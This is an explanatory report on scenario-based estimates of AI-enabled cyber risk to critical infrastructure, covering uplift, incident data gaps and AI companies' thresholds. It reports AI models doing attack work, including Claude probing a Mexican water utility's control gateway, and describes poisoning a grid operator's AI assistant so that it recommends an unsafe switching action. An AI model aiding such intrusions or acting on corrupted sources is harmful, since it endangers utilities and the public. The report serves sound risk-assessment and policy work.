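# Scenario-based estimates of AI-enabled cyber risk to critical infrastructure

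## What is being judged and the terms it needs

A scenario-based estimate of AI-enabled cyber risk is a judgement about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could contribute to an unacceptable cyber attack on critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means the power, water, health, finance and other systems whose loss would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security. Officials and AI developers make such judgements because they have to act before they have the data to calculate the risk. For example, a regulator must decide whether a grid operator may rely on an AI tool, and a company whether it can release a new model, but neither can compute the probability that the decision will lead to a blackout. They can instead set a level of harm that they would not accept, describe roughly how an attack could cause it, and ask whether the AI system makes that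 course of events plausible.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice dated 7 August, discusses Astra, a model the company had not yet released. Based on internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" under its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to classify dangerous abilities. In early September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) placed it at the Critical level. Given the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Both announcements describe what the model can do, but tests of the model alone cannot establish how often someone would use it to attack a power station or what the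 result would be.

### Attacks that use AI and attacks on AI

"AI-enabled cyber risk" covers two things. In the first, an attacker uses AI against infrastructure. Dragos, an industrial security firm, describes an early example in *AI in the Breach*. In January 2026 an unidentified attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, and relied on commercial AI models, chiefly Anthropic's Claude, for much of the technical work. The attacker had not previously aimed to reach industrial equipment, but Claude identified one server as a gateway to the utility's control systems, rated it a valuable target and tried to get past its login. The attempts failed, and Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

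In the other kind of risk, the attacker targets the AI itself. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) imagine an electricity transmission operator whose staff consult an AI assistant about faults and maintenance. The assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant then recommends a switching action that looks correct but is unsafe. A tired staff member, short of time, follows the advice and strains neighbouring parts of the grid.

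These two risks require different evidence, and different parties decide how to handle them. Judging an attack like the one in Monterrey requires knowing what the model can do for an attacker, and the developer can withhold or restrict the model. The risk from the corrupted assistant depends on how much the operator relies on it, and the operator can choose not to install it. The attacker who corrupts the assistant does not need to use AI. A single incident can involve both risks, and Thapa and colleagues let the attacker in their grid example have some help from AI.

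The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) drew nearly the same line in its 2024 guidelines for infrastructure. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, the underlying analysis separated attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in the design of AI. A design failure needs no attacker, so it is neither kind of cyber risk, even if the result looks the same to operators. The risks were still hard to assess once sorted, and later that year a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that DHS's guidance on assessing them needed to improve (*DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, 2024).

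The method comes from MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023), which proposes judging AI with broad "working definition" scenarios that are just detailed enough to show whether a harm could reach a threshold's order of magnitude. MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and its analyst Chris Sledjeski wrote the paper while Congress was debating whether to regulate AI in infrastructure. The paper covers attacks on AI functions inside infrastructure, as in the grid example, whereas most work since 2025 concerns attackers who use AI. An exception is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US infrastructure security agency, wrote with partners at home and in six other countries. It warns that attackers can manipulate AI data and models to produce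 wrong results or bypass safety measures.

Applying MITRE's scenarios to a general-purpose model means using them for a different problem. Someone assessing the grid assistant knows which service is at stake and what the tool does there, but someone assessing a new model has to assume an attacker, a target and a route between them, and any of these assumptions could be wrong.

### Risk, and three ways to state it

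Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its severity. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a 2012 manual from the US standards agency, divides likelihood into the chance that someone starts an attack and the chance that the attack, once started, does harm. Assessors estimate the likelihood of a deliberate attack from the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. The estimate also needs a time period, because an attack that is unlikely in the next six months may be likely over the next twenty years.

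Assessors can express the result in words, in scores or in measured units. An invented example is the risk that, within the next year, attackers who use a certain AI model will stop a city's water treatment for three days.

A qualitative estimate puts this risk in named categories. It rates the likelihood as low because few groups have both the desire and the access, and the severity as high because several hundred thousand people would lose safe drinking water. Decision makers can understand these ratings immediately. However, NIST points out that having only a few categories makes it hard to rank risks against each other, and that experts who draw on their own experience may give quite different ratings unless each category has a clear definition or example.

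A semi-quantitative estimate uses numbered bands or scores that are not based on measured probabilities. On a scale of 0 to 100, the assessor might give the water outage 25 for likelihood and 80 for severity. The 25 means that the outage is judged more likely than risks scored 15, not that it has a 25 per cent chance of happening, and it has no meaning outside that exercise. One of NIST's illustrations divides such a scale into five bands, one running from 36 to 70 and the next from 71 to 85. A reader who sees only the bands would see a difference between scores of 70 and 71, which are almost the same, and none between 36 and 70, which are far apart.

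A quantitative estimate uses numbers that mean the same thing outside the estimate, such as probabilities and dollar amounts. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone attempts the attack this year and a 5 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance of the outage is then 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one in two hundred. If the outage would cost $400 million, the expected loss is 0.005 × $400 million = $2 million a year, which a utility can compare with the cost of better defences.

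That arithmetic does not show where the 10 and the 5 per cent came from. If they are one expert's guesses, the estimate looks better founded than the word "low" but is not. NIST warns that rigour falls sharply when subjective judgements are buried inside a calculation. The expected loss also hides severity, which matters a great deal for catastrophes. An even chance each year of losing $4 million gives the same expected loss as the water outage, $2 million a year, but only the outage might be judged "unacceptable". A judgement about extreme harm therefore has to treat severity as a separate quantity, which NIST's definition permits because it lets assessors report a risk as several values instead of one.

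### Scenario, baseline and uplift

A scenario describes a chain from an attacker or fault, through a system, to a harm. NIST defines a "threat scenario" more narrowly, as a set of separate events, ordered in time and traced to one or more sources, that ends in adverse effects. The order matters because an attacker can reach some weaknesses only after exploiting others. In Monterrey, the gateway server was of no use to the attacker until the office network had been compromised. A list that rated each weakness separately would miss that dependence. NIST also values scenarios because people who have to act on an assessment can follow a story.

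NIST associates scenarios with events that an analyst has specified in great detail, but MITRE's working-definition scenarios omit most of the detail. A chain of events described so briefly can show that a harm is conceivable and roughly how large it would be, but not how probable it is, because the description often omits the steps that would fail in practice.

Judging an AI system also requires a baseline, which is what attackers could do without it. Uplift is the increase over that baseline, and it can be an increase in the number of attackers, their reach, speed or success, or the damage they do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) makes comparison with a suitable base case one of its main principles, because without it nobody can tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one.

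The invented water outage shows how uplift compounds. Suppose that without the model the chance of an attempt would be 5 per cent and the chance of it succeeding 2 per cent. The baseline risk is then 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one in a thousand, compared with one in two hundred with the model. The model doubles the chance of an attempt and makes each attempt two and a half times as likely to succeed, so the risk is five times as high. An assessor who looked only at a given attacker's chance of success would miss the added risk from people who would not otherwise have tried.

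In real cases, it is harder to separate AI's contribution from what the attacker could have done without it. Dragos found nothing new in the Monterrey attacker's techniques, most of which anyone could look up. It judged that AI cut the time needed to make tools from days or weeks to hours and led an attacker with no evident knowledge of industrial systems to one of them. That is uplift in speed and reach, but not yet in damage. The judgement relies on what analysts know of manual intrusions, because no one can rerun the attack with the same attacker and no AI.

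The baseline also changes over time because it includes every other AI system that attackers can already obtain. A new model may therefore add little to what last year's models offer. If each release counts as acceptable because it adds little to the one before, attackers' capabilities can grow substantially over many releases even though no single release added much.

### Three kinds of threshold

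A threshold turns an estimate into a decision, but writers on AI use the word for different quantities. A consequence threshold is a level of harm, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, above which an outcome counts as unacceptable. MITRE proposes consequence thresholds, with lives lost and economic damage among the possible measures. A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level, is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards. A risk threshold limits likelihood and severity together. For the water utility, a consequence threshold might be a week without safe water for half a million people, and a risk threshold might be a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of that outage. The corresponding capability threshold might be an AI's ability to break into a well-defended industrial network without human help.

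Developers favour capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities before release. But capability is only a proxy for risk, and Raman and colleagues call it an imperfect one. A model that exceeds the threshold can do no harm because safeguards hold or nobody misuses it, while one well below it can still help someone break into a poorly defended utility, where ordinary techniques are enough. Some researchers would therefore base thresholds directly on risk. Raman and colleagues find this difficult too, because estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range when the rule needs a specific cutoff.

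The vocabulary is not settled. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They could base these on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which a model is used, so a company can announce a "risk threshold" that contains no likelihood. Laws and policies have also used compute thresholds, which select models for closer inspection by the amount of computation they require but do not measure harm.

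### Infrastructure, operational technology and physical harm

US law limits the term critical infrastructure to systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. A 2013 presidential directive named sixteen sectors, from dams to financial services. Thapa and colleagues use a wider test, under which disruption need only "significantly affect" public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services. Two days without water in one town would surely meet that test, but would hardly be debilitating to the nation as the US definition requires.

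Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) attributes many of the differences between OT and office computing to the fact that the logic OT executes has a "direct effect on the physical world." Typically, a sensor measures the state of a process, and a controller compares the reading with the value engineers have set, then signals a pump or valve to adjust the process. This loop repeats, often with no person involved.

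An attacker can do harm at several points in that loop. Altered commands or alarm limits can damage equipment or endanger lives. False readings can hide the change from operators or lead them to take the wrong action. If the attacker also disables the separate safety systems that should shut a process down, there may be little left to prevent a bad command from injuring someone. Stealing office files does not cause physical damage, and an office can usually restore lost data from a copy, but a utility cannot restore a wrecked transformer that way. NIST adds that OT was once largely cut off from other networks but has become less so as operators connected it to business systems, so an intruder in a utility's office network may be able to reach the systems that control its pumps.

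AI is now used on both sides of that connection. According to CISA, small predictive models typically run close to the equipment, for instance to spot faults, while large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically run on the business networks. A corrupted language model would therefore often affect the machinery through a person who trusts its advice, as in the grid example.

Security specialists use three properties to describe what an attack takes away, and these properties are not equally important in OT. Availability means that people can use a system or its data when they need to. Integrity means that data, commands and software are correct and nobody has altered them without permission. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see information.

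## Why the data for a numerical estimate are missing

MITRE argued for broad scenarios partly because it expected in 2023 that complete data would not be "consistently available" to set clean numerical thresholds. At the end of 2026 such data are still not consistently available, because some of the records do not exist and the holders of others keep them private.

To estimate the risk from attackers who use AI, an assessor needs at least four quantities:

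expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The assessor needs each of them twice, once for the baseline and once with the AI system.

| Quantity | Records in 2026 | Main holders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Profiles of known groups | Intelligence agencies, security firms |
| Attempts per year | Reported incidents, without the attempts nobody noticed | National cyber agencies, police, regulators |
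| Chance of success | Surveys and case reports, with few failures among them | Victims and the firms that investigate for them |
| Damage per success | Company accounts and insurance claims, with little on harm to the public | Companies, insurers |
| AI's effect on each | Scattered case reports | AI developers, security firms |

Errors in these quantities multiply. Suppose an assessor knows each of the four to within a factor of three in either direction. If all four errors are in the same direction, the expected loss could be wrong by a factor of up to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. Independent errors partly cancel, but the comparable margin for the product is still about a factor of nine. Neither figure accounts for the effects of AI.

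### What the public counts contain

Attacks that stop physical operations are the closest thing in the public record to the harms at issue. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 of them worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Ginter works for Waterfall, which sells security equipment to industrial operators, and Hale and Walhof work for ICS STRIVE, which keeps a repository of incidents. They included only deliberate attacks with a physical consequence, such as halted production, damaged equipment or an injury. The attacks also had to hit manufacturing, transport, building automation, heavy industry or industrial infrastructure, and appear in public sources that the team trusted. An attack that disabled only office computers counts if it stopped physical work.

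Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, prefers this report to those of other security vendors because of its criteria and because an appendix lists every incident, so readers can check the count. The report is still poorly suited to estimating risk to critical infrastructure. Only seven of the 57 attacks were in oil and gas, water, electric power, or metals and mining. Another 14 were in transport, where the effects included a grounded ship and cancelled flights. The team leaves out hospitals and telephone networks because they are too unlike industrial sites, so the count cannot be used to estimate risk to health care.

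It also leaves out near misses. In December 2025, attackers whom Ginter and colleagues link to the Russian state broke into more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites and wiped control devices. They also hit control equipment at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Power and heat kept flowing, so the attack is not among the 57. Someone estimating the chance of a successful attack would want to include it, because it came much closer to causing an outage than most intrusions.

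The public reports on the attacks that did count often lack detail. In 2025, 65 per cent of them did not explain how the attack interrupted operations. In earlier years, attackers compromised OT directly in roughly 30 per cent of cases. In another 30 per cent the operator shut the plant down as a precaution, and in another 30 per cent the plant depended on an office system that stopped working. The rest resulted from trouble at a supplier or customer. This breakdown matters for judging AI because attackers who provoke a precautionary shutdown need no knowledge of industrial equipment, so a model that supplies such knowledge would not have helped them. Ginter and colleagues have stopped publishing the breakdown because they lack the data.

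### What a quiet record can rule out

With counts this small, it is hard to tell a trend from chance. Peterson points out that attacks by states fell from six to three, while attacks by hacktivists, who are mostly amateurs with a political cause, rose from one to eleven, and he concludes that percentages are no use for numbers of this size. The fall in state attacks could easily be chance: if each of nine attacks is equally likely to land in either year, a split of six to three or wider occurs about half the time. The rise in hacktivist attacks is too large to put down to chance if the attacks were independent of each other. But at least five of 2025's 14 state and hacktivist attacks arose from Russia's war in Ukraine, and attacks that arise from a war come in clusters, not independently.

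For catastrophic attacks, the count may be zero. Suppose that no attack above some chosen level of harm has occurred in 25 years. If such attacks happen independently, at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which so quiet a record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

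With T = 25, the bound is 3/25, or about 12 per cent a year. To show by this method that the yearly risk is below one in ten thousand, a regulator would need 30,000 years without an event.

Most of those 25 years also predate capable AI, so they provide no evidence about attackers who have it. If such AI has been available for two years, the bound becomes 3/2 = 1.5 attacks a year, which excludes only very high rates. Even if catastrophic attacks now happened once a year on average, there would be a 14 per cent chance of seeing none in two years. The record is equally weak evidence about whether the rate has changed. If AI had raised the rate tenfold two years ago, from one attack in 50 years to one in five, the chance of seeing no attack since would still be e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent.

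The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Engineers have other reasons to think a long regional blackout is hard to cause, such as the number of separate systems an attacker would have to defeat. But those reasons come from knowledge of the grid, not from counting attacks.

An assessor can get more events by including less harmful ones, but then has to extrapolate from small losses to large ones. A few events also account for most of the total loss. In 2025 an attack, apparently ransomware, closed the British factories of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for over a month. Ginter and colleagues put the total cost to the British economy at about $2.5 billion. If the other 56 attacks that year had cost $5 million each, the average for all 57 would be about $49 million, compared with $5 million without Jaguar Land Rover. Counts of affected sites have the same problem.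 According to Peterson, the previous year's edition of their report showed a 146 per cent rise in the number of sites affected, largely because of three incidents that hit 600, 200 and 156 sites.

Even for one well-reported attack, the damage estimate depends on whose losses the assessor includes. Jaguar Land Rover reported direct recovery costs of $258 million, and outside estimates put its total losses at roughly $1 billion. The figure for the whole economy is nearly ten times the direct recovery costs.

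### Silent victims and an unfinished reporting rule

Companies have legal reasons to say little about cyber incidents. Ginter and colleagues suggest that fines and prosecutions for inaccurate statements have led lawyers to advise disclosing only the minimum the law requires, which in most jurisdictions is whatever might influence an investor. Power companies in North America and infrastructure operators in Germany must report incidents to the authorities, but almost none of those reports reach the public.

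Ginter and colleagues nevertheless doubt that companies are hiding many serious attacks. People notice blackouts, and the team has heard nothing from incident responders that suggests many attacks are hidden. They also cite a survey of 330 respondents by SANS, a security training organisation, in which only about ten reported an incident that degraded or stopped an engineering system, including incidents caused by staff mistakes. Their argument is good for regional blackouts but weaker for smaller events. TrendAI's *UK power facility cyberattack shutdown* relays a report in the *Telegraph* that an attack linked to Iran disabled a British power-generation facility for four days, and nobody has publicly identified the facility. The argument also does not apply to failed attempts, which cause no visible harm, though an assessor must count them to work out the chance of success.

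In 2022, the US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) to fill part of the gap. Once CISA's rule under the act takes effect, the organisations it covers will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident after they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the review was still pending on 10 November, and that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

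The government has not published the final draft, so it is unclear how far CISA changed the proposal after companies objected to its scope and burden, as the law firm Wiley observed in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The legal protections for voluntary sharing are also uncertain. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap measure keeps companies' liability protections in place only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035.

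CIRCIA should improve the count of incidents but may reveal little about AI's part in them. In November CISA introduced a more detailed incident reporting form. It has categories for malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insiders, and uses the terms of ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods, to describe what the attacker did. None of those four categories records whether the attacker used AI.

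### AI without a trace, and attackers who adapt

Many victims could not say whether AI was involved, even if a reporting form included the question. Dragos could describe AI's role in the Monterrey intrusion because it had 350 files and other traces to examine, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026). Without this evidence, the intrusion might have looked like any other.

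AI developers have better evidence, because they can examine how customers use their models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) begins with two cases from 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and extort them. In the other, AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a Chinese state-backed spying campaign. Both accounts come from Anthropic's investigations into misuse of its own models. No developer has comparable logs when attackers download an open model and run it on their own machines, so the known cases may not be typical.

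Databases of AI incidents do not solve this problem, because they count different kinds of event together. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify events. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) classes the Monterrey case as an AI incident because the attackers stole data, although they failed to breach the control systems. OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an entry from August, gives the same label to attacks using AI-written code designed to take control of industrial systems. A count that includes both would not show how often AI-assisted attacks disrupt a service. The Monterrey intrusion would not count under the criteria of Ginter and colleagues.

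Past attacks also give a poor picture of what attackers could do, because attackers choose their methods. Ginter and colleagues argue that state teams use the cheapest tool that will do the job, since an advanced one loses value once defenders have seen it. States can also hold back from attacking. GAO cites a US warning from February 2024 that Chinese state-backed groups were seeking access to infrastructure networks so that they could attack in a major crisis or conflict. Such access does not add to a count of disruptions until a government uses it, and many attacks could then follow at once. The calculation with a constant yearly rate assumes that attacks do not cluster in this way.

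The fall in consequential breaches of operational technology (OT) in 2025 may partly reflect a change in criminals' methods. Some ransomware groups now steal data without encrypting the victim's systems, which is less likely to stop a factory. Police operations and the disappearance of a major supplier of criminal services may also have contributed, though Ginter, in *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, calls such explanations speculation. He and his colleagues expect ransomware to resume growing at 30 to 60 per cent a year if nothing else changes, whereas a trend fitted to the latest two years would predict a further decline.

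AI changes in the time it takes to collect a year's records. The 57 attacks of 2025 happened before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A count for 2026 will cover only about four months in which that model was available, and attackers may be using a different model by the time anyone publishes the count.

### Which services depend on AI

An assessor estimating the other kind of risk, cyber attacks on AI functions inside infrastructure, also has to know which services rely on AI and for what. MITRE found in 2023 that figures on AI adoption in each sector were not well developed, and suggested asking the federal agencies responsible for those sectors. A presidential order that October gave those agencies 90 days to assess the risks from AI, including both kinds of cyber risk.

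GAO reviewed the 17 assessments that resulted. All identified uses of AI, and most described threats, weaknesses and possible impacts. Only one gave the likelihood of harm, and none combined likelihood and magnitude into a level of risk. Most agencies said they lacked data on how their sectors used AI and what could go wrong. CISA officials warned that historical data might remain limited because the technology was still emerging.

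However, missing data were only part of the explanation. DHS's template had not asked for likelihood, and the agencies considered 90 days too short, so the review does not rule out that they could have produced rough estimates. In August 2024, DHS issued a better template that allowed for percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it still did not fully address likelihood and recommended that DHS correct this. DHS agreed and planned to finish by 31 March 2025. In February 2026, GAO listed the recommendation as still open, with completion now expected by 31 March 2027. DHS attributed the delay to a wider review of federal infrastructure policy.

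Even with better figures on AI use, the attacks themselves would be hard to spot. Ginter and colleagues exclude human errors and software failures from their count, as any count of attacks must. In the grid assistant example, however, the visible event is a staff member's unsafe switching action. Investigators would record the action as human error unless they traced the assistant's advice back to a corrupted document.

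### What existing records can supply

Some researchers think the available evidence can support much more than a broad scenario. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds and propose combining different kinds of evidence in a model with explicit uncertainty. They try this on phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to obtain passwords or access. Phishing is a promising starting point because it happens constantly. Later steps in an infrastructure attack, such as moving from an office network to the controls of a pump, are much rarer, and assessors would need experts' estimates to fill gaps in the data.

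Incident records are most useful for estimating how often common attacks occur. In the industries that Ginter and colleagues follow, mandatory reports to the German authorities rose by 40 per cent in 2023, 52 per cent in 2024 and 6 per cent in the year to mid-2025. This is evidence of a trend, but the reports include thefts of employees' data as well as attempts to disrupt a service. In Britain, according to TrendAI, the National Cyber Security Centre dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting national infrastructure and its supporting organisations in a year, and linked three quarters of them to hostile states. Dividing the three state attacks with physical effects in the 2025 count by these roughly 150 British incidents gives 2 per cent, which is not a valid estimate of the chance of success. The three attacks come from a worldwide count, and many of the British intrusions may have been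 spying with no attempt at disruption.

Insurers can estimate how often their customers make a claim and what an ordinary claim costs, so they are better placed than anyone to price a ransomware attack on a mid-sized manufacturer. But claims trends differ widely between insurers. Ginter and colleagues cite one insurer whose ransomware claims fell by 3 per cent from 2023 to 2024, and another whose cyber claims fell by 53 per cent between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Because these figures cover different periods, customers and types of claim, neither represents the economy as a whole. Claims also leave out most of what uninsured households and businesses would lose in a long blackout, and those losses are the larger part of the harm that regulators fear.

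Threat intelligence, the information that governments and security firms gather on attackers, helps estimate the number of capable groups and identify their methods. Its count of groups is a minimum because it excludes those that nobody has detected. Threat intelligence and developers' reports provide most of the public evidence that attackers use AI.

The largest gap remains AI's effect on an attack's chance of success and on the damage, because, as in Monterrey, nobody can observe the same attack without the model. For example, Jackson and colleagues report that the AI company Magic's safety policy sets one threshold at the point where a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of "breaking critical infrastructure" to a tenth or less. To apply that threshold, Magic would have to know what such an attack costs without the model, but neither insurance claims nor incident reports contain attackers'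 budgets.

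## Setting the threshold for unacceptable harm

A regulator or company has to choose whether its threshold will limit the harm itself, the AI's abilities, or the risk. That choice determines which of the missing data matter.

A consequence threshold requires the least knowledge. To judge whether losing a city's water treatment would exceed it, an assessor has to know how many people the plant serves, how long an outage could last and how people would get water in the meantime. The utility's engineers and the city's emergency planners know most of this, and nobody has to estimate how often attackers will try. On its own, though, a consequence threshold is too broad. An email program could contribute to a blackout, since intruders often start with a deceptive message, yet no regulator would ban email from a power company. The assessor also has to judge whether the events leading to the harm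 are plausible, and MITRE's broad scenarios are meant for that.

A capability threshold requires test results and a reason to believe that the capability leads to the harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability most closely only if it has a plausible causal path to severe harm, tests can measure something close to that harm, and the harm would be immediate or irremediable. The outcome must also be new, meaning that nobody could have achieved it at that scale or cost with the tools of, for example, 2021. Most of these conditions concern attackers, defenders and society, so tests of a model cannot settle whether they are met.

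A risk threshold requires all of this plus an estimate of likelihood, which depends on the quantities with the poorest records. This probably helps explain why most published limits on AI's cyber abilities are capability thresholds, and why rules framed in terms of risk often quantify only the harm.

### What the laws count as too much

MITRE thought it easiest to take the threshold from the existing definition of critical infrastructure in US law, which uses a test of "debilitating" impact. The definition doesn't quantify "debilitating", so two officials could read the statute and still disagree about whether three days without card payments would debilitate the economy.

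California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, sets numerical thresholds for harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with that act and with European rules, covers "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The framework quantifies the harm but describes its likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". A cyber attack can plausibly cause $1 billion in losses. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover killed nobody, but it would fall roughly at the limit if only the company's losses counted, and well above it if losses across the British economy were included.

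The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. The Code, published in July 2025, sets no numerical threshold for unacceptable risk. Each company defines its own risk tiers and compares its results with them. Companies may express risk in words, scores or measured units, so a rating such as "moderate" is allowed. OpenAI says that it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm from cyber offence, but its three published cyber tiers describe only what a model can do.

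### The companies' thresholds side by side

Much of the companies' wording concerns zero-day exploits, which use a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A "hardened" target is one that its owners have deliberately made difficult to attack. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI give the wording that Jackson and colleagues recorded in January 2026.

| Company and version | Cyber threshold, in summary | What it limits |
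|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Critical: develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Capability |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | None among its main thresholds; a separate compliance framework has cyber tiers | — |
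| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Capability, defined by its effect on expected harm |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network; automated discovery and use of zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them; widespread losses from automated fraud | Outcome, tied to enabling capabilities |
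| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (2025) | High: meaningful uplift to low- or medium-skilled attackers in highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. Critical: meaningful uplift to a low-skilled attacker in finding and exploiting major flaws, or novel and effective strategies against hardened targets for experts | Capability |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | No cyber capability threshold yet; defines a catastrophic event as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Consequence |

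Few of these thresholds specifically address infrastructure, though Microsoft explicitly mentions critical infrastructure. Meta's three outcomes concern company networks, popular software and fraud, so a model could make it much easier to shut down a water plant that runs on outdated equipment without producing any of them. Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm" is the closest to a risk threshold, but it includes no number for likelihood or severity. Meta calls its limits risk thresholds, although they don't include likelihood.

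Some of the texts have changed or soon will. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, described an ability to enhance or automate "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the thresholds in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Anthropic now covers cyber offence in a separate document, published to comply with SB 53, that sorts models into tiers. Anyone who read only the better-known policy could wrongly conclude that the company had stopped assessing cyber risk.

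OpenAI restated its Critical threshold without change on 7 August 2026. Eleven days later, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework, and Axios described the rewriting as under way in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The wording in the table may therefore change.

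### How arbitrary the figures are

MITRE conceded that any number chosen for such a threshold is "arbitrary to a certain extent", and the companies' figures support this. OpenAI has different thresholds in two documents. Its Preparedness Framework defines harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. If that means at least 2,000 people or $200 billion, those figures are 40 and 200 times the ones in its governance framework, which are 50 people and $1 billion. OpenAI says it has two documents because one sets out how it meets its legal obligations and the other how it manages the most serious risks, which explains why the figures differ but doesn't justify either set.

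The pairs of figures also imply different exchange rates between lives and money, though nobody seems to have chosen these rates deliberately. If the two harms in each definition are equally bad, a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion equates one death with $20 million, and xAI's threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion equates one death with $10 million. OpenAI's higher definition equates each death or grave injury with about $100 million.

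The arbitrariness of the threshold matters less when a scenario's harm is far above or below it. An attack that cost $300 billion would exceed every threshold above, while one that cost $3 million would exceed none. Since MITRE's scenarios are meant only to get the order of magnitude right, an assessor can often reach a verdict without defending an exact threshold. The choice of threshold does determine the verdict for harms in between, such as a loss of $2.5 billion, and serious cyber attacks have so far tended to fall in that range or below it.

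MITRE's answer to the problem was to borrow the values the US government already uses to decide what is critical, including those behind a list of vital companies it drew up under a 2013 order, on the grounds that using them "at least provides consistency". This is a reasonable argument for a government. If officials demand stronger protection for a dam above a certain level of possible damage, it is hard to justify a much higher or lower level for the AI that runs the dam. But the Department of Homeland Security does not publish the values, so companies cannot use them to set their own thresholds, and outsiders cannot check whether a company's thresholds match them.

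A borrowed threshold may also be wrong for AI. Suppose a government counts a facility as critical if its loss would cost $5 billion. Now suppose 200 water utilities use the same AI model to control chemical dosing, and a failure at any one of them would cost $50 million. No single utility comes near the threshold, but an attacker who found a flaw in the shared model could disrupt all 200, at a cost of 200 × $50 million = $10 billion.

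The shared model also makes simultaneous failures more likely. If each of the 200 utilities had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, two would fail in an average year, and the chance of ten or more failing would be less than one in 20,000. If there were instead a 1 per cent chance each year that someone exploited the common flaw and all 200 failed together, the average would still be two failures a year, but the chance of ten or more failing would be 1 per cent. MITRE warned that flaws in widely used models could spread disruption across dozens of industries, but it did not say how to adjust the borrowed value for this. The simplest correction would be to add up the harm from every site that a single flaw could affect.

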